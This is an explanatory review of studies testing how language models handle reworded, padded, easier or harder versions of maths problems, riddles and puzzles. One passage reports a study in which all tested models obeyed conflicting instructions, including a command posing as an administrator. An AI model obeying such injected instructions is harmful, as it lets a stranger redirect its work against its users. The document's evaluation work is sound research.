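None of this applies to the irrelevant clauses, which the statistical study left out, and a fall of 67 points is far too large to be chance. The test items themselves are open to doubt, though, because almost every number in a school problem matters. A reader who learns that five kiwis were small may wonder whether to count them.

In March 2026 a rerun tested this doubt with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not published its irrelevant-clause items, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style for a sample of the ordinary variants, and 945 were usable. On all 945, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant ones. On the 117 it judged truly irrelevant, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

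GPT-4o was one of the models in the original study, and its drop disappeared along with the others' when the clauses were filtered, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. The newer models also still had trouble with the unfiltered clauses. The choice of items made the difference, and the simplest reading is that the models were acting on information that a reasonable person might also have used.

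Only 12% of the items survived the filtering, so the filtered result could miss a modest drop. Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36%. The drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor did the filtering, which is reassuring, but the two auditors' agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they were not measuring ambiguity very precisely.

More seriously, the filter may have removed the hardest of the fair distractors. It rejected one clause saying that the goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before, on the grounds that the question then contained two prices and either might be valid. But most people asked what the goods cost now would ignore last month's price. A model that tends to use the old price may also tend to treat the clause as ambiguous, in which case the audit discards the items that would expose the weakness. However, some of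 the clauses that passed were still fairly hard, such as a discount that applied only to purchases of 50 or more when the customer was buying fewer.

At least one error in the original study is hard to excuse as a fair reading of the question. The question asks what Liam should pay for school supplies now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90. Another item is more debatable. It asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader might well think the donation should affect the answer.

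People could settle this better than another language model could. If nearly everyone who reads a rejected item gives the same answer, the clause is a fair distractor and the item should go back into the test. Until someone tests this with people, the famous drop is weak evidence that models cannot reason, and the rerun is only moderately good evidence that current models ignore truly irrelevant information.

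### New stories around the same numbers

Swapping names and numbers leaves most of a question's text in place. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changes the story but keeps the numbers, the calculation and the answer. In one example, Susan bakes 100 cookies for her six nephews and her husband takes four of them. In the variant, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for six cousins and finds four of them spoiled. Language models wrote the variants either by retelling the question or by working backwards from the solution to a new question. A program checked that the numbers were unchanged, another language model checked that the answer still fitted the question, and human reviewers checked all the remaining variants.

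The researchers, who work at Oracle, used the same 100 seed items as the Apple study. They tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which the paper counts as 14 models. The set includes GPT-5.1, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 4. It is much more recent than the models of 2024, though none of these was at the frontier by late 2026. All 14 did significantly worse on the new stories, by 4.0 points on average. Scores fell by 1.2 points on plain paraphrases of the originals, by 2.4 on the GSM-Symbolic variants, and by 8.3 when the researchers also rewrote the stories of those variants.

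These averages depend heavily on how Singh and colleagues filtered the variants. Before the test, three other models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B) attempted every variant. If all three solved a variant, the researchers kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original, and narrowing the limits on similarity removed more of these easy variants. The average loss on the new stories was 2.3 points with no filter, 4.0 with the medium setting, and 12.0 when they removed every variant that all three models had solved. On the rewritten GSM-Symbolic items, Grok 3 lost 2, 7 or 26 points depending on the setting.

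This is the selection effect that Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measured with images, where a test becomes harder because its builders keep the items that other models get wrong. The unfiltered figure is the fairest estimate of how much a new story lowers scores. The drop is about the same as the one from new names and numbers, and half of it might be due to rewording alone. Even without the filter, scores fell in all 14 settings, significantly in 11. Models with extended reasoning lost only slightly less than the rest.

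A few of the variants also require more work than their originals. In one original, a shopper has $1,100 and ends up with $11 in change. In a variant, she ends up with 1% of her money, so the solver must first calculate the $11. Singh and colleagues report that such versions are often harder for models, and they list this among the ways wording misleads models, but the difficulty comes at least partly from the extra step. Other failures are better evidence of brittleness, as when a mixture of cents and dollars in the text led models to read $1,200 as $12.

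### How much change a model can take

Most of these tests make one change of one size, so they can't show whether a model fails gradually or all at once. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 seed items at five levels of severity. Six kinds of change were meant to leave the correct answer the same: paraphrase, misspellings, altered layout, irrelevant sentences, harmless padding and conflicting instructions. A seventh was meant to change it by making the questions unanswerable. Golsefid ran the full test of 4,473 items on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model phi4-mini.

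A language model wrote the altered versions, and it didn't always change the text as much as instructed. For most kinds of change, Golsefid therefore assigned the level afterwards, based on the share of characters that differed from the original. The study defines a collapse point as the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the unaltered questions. For a model that starts at 95%, that means below 76%. Because the threshold depends on the starting score, a model does not count as collapsed just because it started with a low score.

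The stronger models handled paraphrases, misspellings and new layouts well. GPT-4o-mini failed badly when context was added, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had no trouble with it. A single robustness score would hide the fact that two models can fail on different kinds of edits. All four models failed badly when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion of the wrong operation to a command presented as coming from an administrator.

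The last result matters to anyone who deploys a model, but it is weak evidence about arithmetic, because a model that subtracts when a supposed administrator tells it to may still be able to add. The character count is also a rough measure of how severe an edit is. A new layout can change much of the text without affecting the problem, while the edit that took the phone call from $31 to $30 would count as a very small change.

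### Stable averages with flipped answers

A model can keep the same average on a set of variants while its answers to individual questions change, because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma-2-2b-it got 42.0% of the original questions right and 41.8% of the variants. But on 6 of the 100 templates, its accuracy on the original differed from its accuracy on the variants by more than 80 points. On each of those templates, it either solved the original and failed at least 41 of the 50 variants, or failed the original and solved at least 41 of them.

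For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, this happened on 10 templates. So comparing averages can show that a set of edits made the test harder overall, but measuring a model's consistency, which is what matters to a user who rewords a question, requires following each seed item through its variants and counting the changes in both directions.

Some flips happen because the original question is ambiguous. One GSM8K question gives Watson's weekly schedule and weekly bonus and asks what he earned in April, without specifying whether to count April as four weeks or 30 days. Models that had missed this question got it right when a variant specified four weeks. Singh and colleagues found that most of the items on which models improved had ambiguous originals like this one, so improvement on a variant can indicate that the original was badly written.

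### When the old method should fail

A model could pass every test so far by recognising the type of problem and running the usual procedure. Edits that change the solution are meant to catch this, and some of the longer versions in GSM-Symbolic do change it. In the phone problem, the first added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The second adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18. The old two-rate method gives $31 for both versions.

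Accuracy fell sharply for most of the 2024 models as the clauses were added, but o1-preview did about as well with two extra clauses as with none, so it evidently took account of the new conditions. It is less clear whether the weaker models ignored them. The longer problems require a new method and more steps, so they would be harder even for a model that understood them. Counting how often the wrong answer was $31 would help to separate the two explanations, but Mirzadeh and colleagues published only the accuracy on these versions.

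MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark of altered competition problems that Golsefid discusses, addresses this with two sets of problems. The simple variants can be solved by the original method, while the hard variants look similar but need a different one. If a model does well on the simple variants and badly on the hard ones, unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the cause. But the new method may also be more difficult. The comparison is cleaner when the edit makes the problem easier, as with the flat rate of $0.50 a minute or altered versions of famous riddles. If a model still gives the old answer to one of these, it can't have failed because the new problem was too hard.

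Singh and colleagues found a similar case by accident. In one seed question, 20 litres of a grape drink that is two-fifths water is mixed with a peach drink that is four-sixths water. There were 15 litres of the peach drink, but 6 spilled before mixing, so the mixture contains 8 + 6 = 14 litres of water. One faulty variant made the peach drink 60% water, which changes the total to 13.4 litres, but models still answered 14. A single item proves little, but it is hard to see how a model could get 14 from the new figures without having seen the old ones. Human reviewers removed the variant from the benchmark because its answer was wrong, although it was one of the more useful items for detecting memorised answers.

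The most extreme solution-changing edits leave a problem with no solution. If the phone question omits the rate, or says that a 60-minute call began at noon and ended at ten past twelve, the right response is to point this out. Golsefid's seventh kind of change consists of five types of such questions. A language model graded the responses, giving full marks for identifying the problem and none for a confident number. The four models reliably objected when essential information was missing or when the question cited invented evidence. All of them did poorly on impossible premises, mostly calculating an answer as if nothing were wrong.

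A model's objection to a question can also be mistaken. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 had to work out how many of a child's 238 toys were bouncy balls, given 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings. It added the three numbers up to 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from the result, and said the problem contained an error. A model that objected to every question would do well on a test of only faulty questions, so the test needs to include sound ones too.

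Evaluators also produce faulty questions accidentally. In one GSM-Symbolic variant, Andre catches six cod, but the text gives only the weights of the first, the second and the last. The template was presumably written for three fish, and the program that filled it in could change the number. A model that correctly pointed out the three missing weights would have been marked wrong under the answer key.

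## Easier versions and failures on simple problems

To find out whether an AI system that solves hard problems also solves easy ones of the same kind, an evaluator has to test it on the easy ones. People often assume that a model with a high score in olympiad mathematics can also do a ten-year-old's homework. Examiners make the same assumption about pupils when they set hard problems and take the easier ones for granted. A pupil who can multiply four-digit numbers on paper can almost certainly multiply 7 by 8, because the long multiplication consists of small ones.

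It is reasonable to assume that a person who can solve olympiad problems can also solve easy ones, because people usually learn a subject starting with the basics. Somebody with a serious gap in basic arithmetic would have got stuck years before the olympiad. A language model doesn't learn from its training text in that order, and the text may contain thousands of olympiad solutions but few explanations of things everybody knows.

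Item response theory makes the same assumption. When the discrimination parameter a is 1, a model with a 50% chance of solving one item should have a 98% chance of solving an item four units easier. If it keeps failing the easier item, either the difficulty ratings are wrong or the two items require different abilities. The second explanation is plausible when the easy task is not part of the hard one, as with counting coffee mugs in a photograph and proving a theorem in number theory. It is less plausible for two-digit and six-digit addition, because the first is part of the second.

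### Mistakes at every level of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the assumption on three families of language models, GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They graded items from tasks such as addition and anagrams by how hard people find them. They compared small models with large ones, and plain models with instruction-tuned ones, which are trained further to follow requests.

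Items that people find easy were mostly easier for the models too. But even the large, tuned models made some mistakes on the easy ones, so users could not safely skip checking the answers at any level of difficulty.

"Less reliable" in the title refers to how the models handled questions they could not answer, not to their overall accuracy. Earlier models often avoided such questions, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong, while a newer one gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The newer model is more accurate, but a user who believes every answer will be misled three times as often. People checking answers in the study also frequently overlooked errors. The models were of the GPT-4 generation or older, so the error rates are out of date.

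### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Models' performance can also differ greatly between versions of a single easy problem. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1 regardless of the number of brothers, because his sisters are Alice and her M sisters.

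The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none of which was above 7. They gave each version to each model at least 30 times with each of three kinds of prompt. The first allowed only the final answer, the second let the model write at any length before answering, and the third did the same but also encouraged it to think carefully.

The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version of the Alice problem and almost never on another, whichever prompt it received. The researchers ran 60 attempts per version. If the true success rate had been 50% on all four versions, about 95% of sets of 60 attempts would have scored between 37% and 63%, so chance can't explain the difference. In GSM-Symbolic, new numbers typically lowered a model's average score by a few points. Averaging over the four versions of the Alice problem would hide the difference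 between them, just as averages hid the flipped answers in that test.

Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed the question to find out which part of the problem caused the trouble. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). The models solved these control problems without the swings in accuracy. The question about the girls is the most useful control because it has the same answer as the original and requires the solver to count Alice. The models could evidently read the numbers, add, and count Alice as a girl, but they had trouble when they had to answer from the brother's point of view.

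The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognise the same structure in different versions of the problem. The results fit this conclusion, but they come from only four versions. Sixty attempts at one pair of numbers give a good estimate of accuracy on that pair, but little information about the other 48 pairs possible when both numbers run from 1 to 7. With some pairs, a wrong method can also produce the right answer. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, a model that mistakenly reports the number of brothers will answer 4, which is correct. Anyone who reuses the template should leave such pairs out, because they can make accuracy swing even when the model makes the same mistake every time.

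Reasoning models did better on average, but the performance of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied widely between versions of the problem, including one in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother and another about friends. These models date from early 2025 or earlier.

A high score from a newer model on the same questions would be hard to interpret, because the Alice problem has been public since 2024 and the model may have trained on it. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on such problems, its performance rose from zero to strong across the versions. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions older and newer than the model, and saw signs that the older ones might have leaked into its training data. A fair retest would need a new story with the same structure, and control questions to go with it.

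### Famous riddles with the puzzle removed

Unlike the Alice problem, an altered version of a famous riddle has a well-known wrong answer that a model can repeat. In one such riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "he is my son", and the listener has to realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If an evaluator leaves out the death and states that the surgeon is the boy's father, there is nothing left to work out. A model that still replies "the surgeon is his mother" has given the answer to the original riddle.

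The edit made the problem easier, so difficulty can't explain this mistake. The reply is the right answer to a text that the model has probably seen many times.

In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Yan and colleagues introduced RoR-Bench, a benchmark they built by changing a phrase in the conditions of elementary-school reasoning problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. Leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could lose 60% of their performance on the altered versions. This result doesn't indicate the error rates of current models.

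One objection is that a person who hears the altered surgeon riddle might also assume the speaker misremembered it and politely give the usual answer. Chatbot users often misquote things, so a model that answers the question they probably meant may be more helpful than one that takes every word literally. An evaluator can test this explanation by stating in the prompt that the wording is deliberate, or by asking the model to list the facts before it answers. If the model lists "the surgeon is the boy's father" and then says that the surgeon is the mother, a charitable reading of the question is no longer a good explanation for the error.

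Altered riddles also soon stop being useful tests. Once the altered surgeon riddle has been widely shared, it is in the training data too, and a model's right answer may come from memory, just as the wrong one did. It is better to alter a less popular puzzle, after checking that the model can give the standard answer to the original. If it can't, it may have no memorised answer to interfere, and a correct reply to the altered version shows only that it can solve an easy problem.

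### Right once and right every time

An easy question is one that people expect a system to get right every time, so a single attempt at it is a weak test. The two measures for repeated attempts, pass@k and pass^k, are simple to calculate for one question. If the chance of success is p and attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

If a model succeeds on 97% of attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is above 99.9%, but the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. A model that seems nearly perfect on a single attempt will therefore fail at least once in more than a tenth of sets of four.

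For a whole test, the result depends on how the mistakes are spread across the questions. Suppose two models both score 97% on single attempts at 100 questions. One has a 97% chance on every question, so its pass^4 is 88.5%. The other always solves 97 questions and never solves the remaining three, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 97%. A user could learn to avoid the second model's few specific weaknesses, but the first model can occasionally slip on any question.

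In practice, p is unknown and the evaluator has n recorded attempts, c of them correct. The usual estimates consider every way of choosing k attempts from the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. tingerwu (2026), in *關於自洽性與不確定性*, a tutorial on such measures, works out pass@4 for a question with two right answers in eight attempts. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts and 15 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 55/70, or about 79%. For the same question, pass^4 is zero, because no choice of four attempts can avoid the wrong ones.

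### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions that requires models to succeed repeatedly and on variants of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model is shown a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it is shown a group of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

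Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family of prompts in the exam contains a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the prompts to limit contamination.

The researchers began with social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. They built a pilot set of 500 prompts, used it to distinguish 23 narrow abilities, and then wrote new seed problems that each targeted one ability. Each seed problem had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to be shocking.

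Each candidate seed also had to produce at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts, four by each of five models (two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5). In all, 321 seeds met these conditions. The final set is smaller, covers 20 of the abilities, and includes only seeds that at least three out of four human raters answered correctly.

They then tested 18 models, sampling each prompt six times, with no web search or code. The main measure is family pass^4. A model succeeds on a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts at each, which makes 16 right answers in a row. If the chances of success on the four prompts are p₁ to p₄ and attempts are independent, the family's score is

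(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^4,

and the benchmark score is the average over the 136 families.

A family can earn partial credit because each prompt is sampled six times and pass^4 is based on four. Under the usual estimate, one mistake in six attempts at one prompt reduces that prompt's pass^4 to C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family gets a third of its credit even if every other answer is right. The published scores are consistent with partial credit of this kind, since the best model's 92.4% would be 125.7 of the 136 families, which can't be a count of perfect families.

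The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The table gives the scores Faisal reports for individual models.

| Model | Single attempts (%) | Family pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 73.7 |
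| Weakest of the 18 | – | 18.6 |

### Fewer broken families than chance would give

The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is much smaller than random mistakes would produce. A family requires 16 right answers, so if mistakes had fallen at random, the top models would have kept only 61.4% of families (0.97^16) free of them. Four independent attempts would give 88.5%, which is close to 85.8%, but that figure is for one prompt rather than a whole family.

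The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 0.978^16, or about 70%, but it actually scored 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. It got about 2.2% of the answers wrong and lost 7.6% of the family credit. If all the mistakes were in families that lost their credit entirely, around 29% of the answers in those families were wrong. This is closer to the model with specific weaknesses than to the one that makes mistakes anywhere.

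Kelly and colleagues want to know whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. They call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4, which suggests they have the ability.

However, family pass@4 is a generous measure, especially for counting. A model that can't tell whether a picture shows three, four or five mugs, and guesses at random among those numbers, will be right at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time. It would show a large gap between its best and its most consistent performance even though it could never count the mugs. The gap also grows with the ordinary error rate. Even a model with a steady 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would have a gap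 of almost 39 points, so the gap is hard to interpret without the single-attempt score.

### What the selection of seeds does to the scores

On the test discussed in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra got about one answer in 45 wrong on single attempts. Rojas concludes that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but that figure is the share of family credit the model lost, and each family requires 16 right answers.

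Even one in 45 is not its error rate on easy questions in general, because the researchers left out seeds that caused no errors. Suppose the five screening models have an error rate of 0.1% per attempt on 90% of easy questions and 5% on the other 10%. Over 20 attempts, a question in the first group has a 2% chance of causing at least one error, and a question in the second group has a 64% chance. The error-prone questions would then make up 10% of the original pool but 78% of the surviving seeds. The average error rate would be about 0.6% on the original pool and about 3.9% on the surviving seeds.

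Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge that the First Exam's name plays on, used a stricter filter. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer at the time, which is partly why the first scores were so low (University of Sydney, 2026). The First Exam kept a seed if at least one of five models made a single error on it. The researchers also screened with models from the first half of 2026 and tested newer ones later, so their results don't simply repeat the failures found in screening.

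The choice of screening models may still have affected the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the seeds test more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than OpenAI's. This could have helped OpenAI's models rank highest, although nothing published so far shows how much. Google could check by recalculating the scores using only the seeds that GPT-5.5 failed, and then using only the seeds that the other models failed.

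With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points either way, which is too wide to separate models with similar scores. The 12-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to attribute to chance.

### Easy for whom?

The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. Each seed in the final set had at most one wrong answer from its four raters. If the 90.8% refers to those same answers, one of the four made a mistake on more than a third of the seeds. People make mistakes even on easy questions that most of them can answer, so a few mistakes by a model are weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A careful person who checked the answer would presumably do better than 90.8%. For a fair comparison with 85.8%, the same people would have to answer whole families of prompts several times.

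Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%. Since a model can make a visual error only on a prompt with an image, the error rate on those prompts must have been at least 1.9 times the rate on text alone. Extra reasoning before the answer also helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, since thinking for longer doesn't give a model a better view of, for example, a letter whose colour it has misread.

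This limits how well the exam can test the assumption that success on hard problems guarantees success on easy ones. A model that proves theorems but miscounts mugs has failed at a different task that people happen to find easy. In terms of the demand scales that Zhou and colleagues developed, the mug question is low on nearly everything except vision. The result should worry someone who wants a model to read gauges or inspect photographs, but it is little evidence about whether the same model can add. The 57 text-only families test the assumption better, and it would be useful to see family pass^4 for them separately.

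Rojas warns people who use models as agents that a success rate of 96% to 98% can still mean failure in most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, with independent errors, a job is more likely to fail than succeed once it reaches 23 steps. But the exam's results show that errors cluster, and when they do, the kind of steps matters more than the number. A long job might succeed nearly every time if it doesn't involve counting objects in pictures, which could make even a short job fail repeatedly.

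Models can score much lower on repeated attempts at real work than on repeated attempts at easy prompts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. That result could come from a model with a 91% chance of getting any question right on each attempt, or from one that always solves 62.5% of the questions and never solves the rest. A company deciding whether to use the model would want to know which, and printing the single-attempt score next to the 62.5% would make it much easier to tell.

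## Harder versions and what a collapse in accuracy means

The Tower of Hanoi is convenient for testing a model at increasing difficulty because the rules stay the same while each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, from 31 moves for five disks to 4,095 for twelve. A player who can solve five disks needs no new knowledge to solve ten, and a simple program can check every move. A model that always solves five disks and never solves ten may still understand the puzzle.

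In June 2025, researchers at Apple drew a broader conclusion of this kind from four such puzzles. Critics answered within days, other groups reran parts of the study, and the Apple researchers revised their paper in reply.

### Four puzzles and a sudden drop

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand on a line with one empty space between them and must swap sides. A piece can slide forward or jump over one piece of the other colour, and the swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks lettered blocks into a given order.

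The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its plain counterpart, V3. They also tested o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each difficulty level without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A simulator carried out the moves and accepted any legal solution, however long, but a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

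On the easiest levels, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on the middle levels, but both kinds scored about zero on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With 25 attempts, though, a model that scores zero could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%.

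Two other results suggested that difficulty alone did not explain the collapse. The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then became shorter near the collapse, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. The shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini and least pronounced in Claude. The researchers also put the solution method into the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models still failed at about the same levels. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might be near a basic limit.

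### Whether the answers were too long to write

The best-known reply is a short comment by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. In the acknowledgements, Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and jokes about the model's mistakes, so the comment is better treated as a list of points to check than as a finished study.

Lawsen's first point was that the answers are very long. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the token limit. This explains failures from 13 disks upwards, but not failures at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of the comment had said that models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, because it assumed that they write out the full list of moves again at every step. Readers pointed out that they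 don't, and Lawsen corrected it. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues that models stop early by choice, and quotes an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the text too long.

Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers above 12 disks from the revised paper and answered the rest of the objection by reporting where the first wrong move occurred. It typically came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and after about 100 of the 1,023 moves with ten. A model that makes a mistake at move 40 has not run out of room to write its answer. The argument would be stronger if the researchers had reported how many failed answers contained an illegal move and how many were correct but unfinished, because only an illegal move is a mistake in solving the puzzle.

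Another way to test the objection is to give the model the current position and ask only for the next few moves, so that no single answer is long. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of three to ten disks, with ten trials at each height. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse. They had trouble from four disks on, often moving disks legally back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

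This is good evidence that the length of the answer was not the main problem. But splitting the answer into parts doesn't reduce the number of moves the model has to get right. An eight-disk tower still needs 255 moves, so a model that occasionally makes a mistake would fail at about the same height with either method.

### River crossings that have no solution

Lawsen's second point was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat has three seats, and the original study included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen adds that the models got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but does not say how often they did so.

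In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the levels with fewer than six pairs. They argue that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. The models typically made their first mistake around the fourth crossing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on solvable crossings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that it had little trouble when the boat had two seats, which is enough for at most three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, which needs close to 200 crossings. With three seats, it struggled with four pairs and struggled most with five pairs.

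The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one short routine solves it. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over, one pair at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. This takes 99 crossings out and 98 back. With five pairs and three seats, no such routine works, and there are few valid solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the evaluator also considers the boat's capacity.

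Lawsen noticed a smaller fault in Blocks World, where the prompt required the shortest solution although the simulator accepted any solution. Finding the shortest is much harder than finding any. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a solution.

### A program instead of a list of moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. He concluded that the models can solve the puzzle and that the original test had measured their ability to type out a long list of moves.

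Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs that solve these puzzles are very common and probably appear in the training data. A model could reproduce such a program without working anything out, just as a student could use software to solve an integral in a calculus exam.

Both sides are partly right, because "can solve the Tower of Hanoi" can mean that a model can state the method or that it can carry the method out move by move. A correct program is evidence of the first ability, but showing the second takes a correct list of moves. The models of early 2025 could write a program that solved the puzzle for 15 disks, but they could list the moves correctly only up to about seven.

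To test whether the program was just memorised, an evaluator could change the rules in a way that changes the solution. If disks could move only between neighbouring pegs, for example, the standard program would be wrong and the minimum for n disks would rise to 3^n − 1 moves. Lawsen tested only the standard puzzle.

### How rare slips produce a cliff

A sudden drop can also appear when a model uses the same method with the same care at every level. Suppose that it makes each move correctly with probability p, that errors are independent, and that it never repairs one. Then its chance of solving a tower of n disks is

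P(success) = p^(2^n − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.9% of moves are right | Success if 99% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | about 0% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | about 0% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, success falls from 88% to 2% between seven and twelve disks, although the model has not changed. The table also shows that a large improvement in accuracy may delay the collapse only slightly. A model that makes one-tenth as many errors can handle about ten times as many moves, but that is only about three more disks, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

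Accuracy appears to drop more steeply in puzzles where the number of moves grows faster with puzzle size. Checker Jumping needs 1,023 moves with 31 pieces of each colour and 4,095 moves with 63. The fall from 36% to 2% would therefore take 32 extra pieces of each colour in Checker Jumping, but only two extra disks in the Tower of Hanoi. An evaluator who plotted accuracy against puzzle size would see a sudden drop in the Tower of Hanoi and a gradual decline in Checker Jumping, even though the error rate per move was the same in both.

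Some models in the Apple study evidently had trouble finding a plan for the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, because rare slips can't explain their failures. The puzzle takes only 11 crossings, so each crossing would have to go wrong about a quarter of the time to bring the success rate down to even 4%.

The simplest version of the formula doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but typically made its first mistake around move 100 with ten. At a constant rate of one error per 100 moves, it would have failed about 27% of the time with five disks, so its error rate must have been higher on the taller tower.

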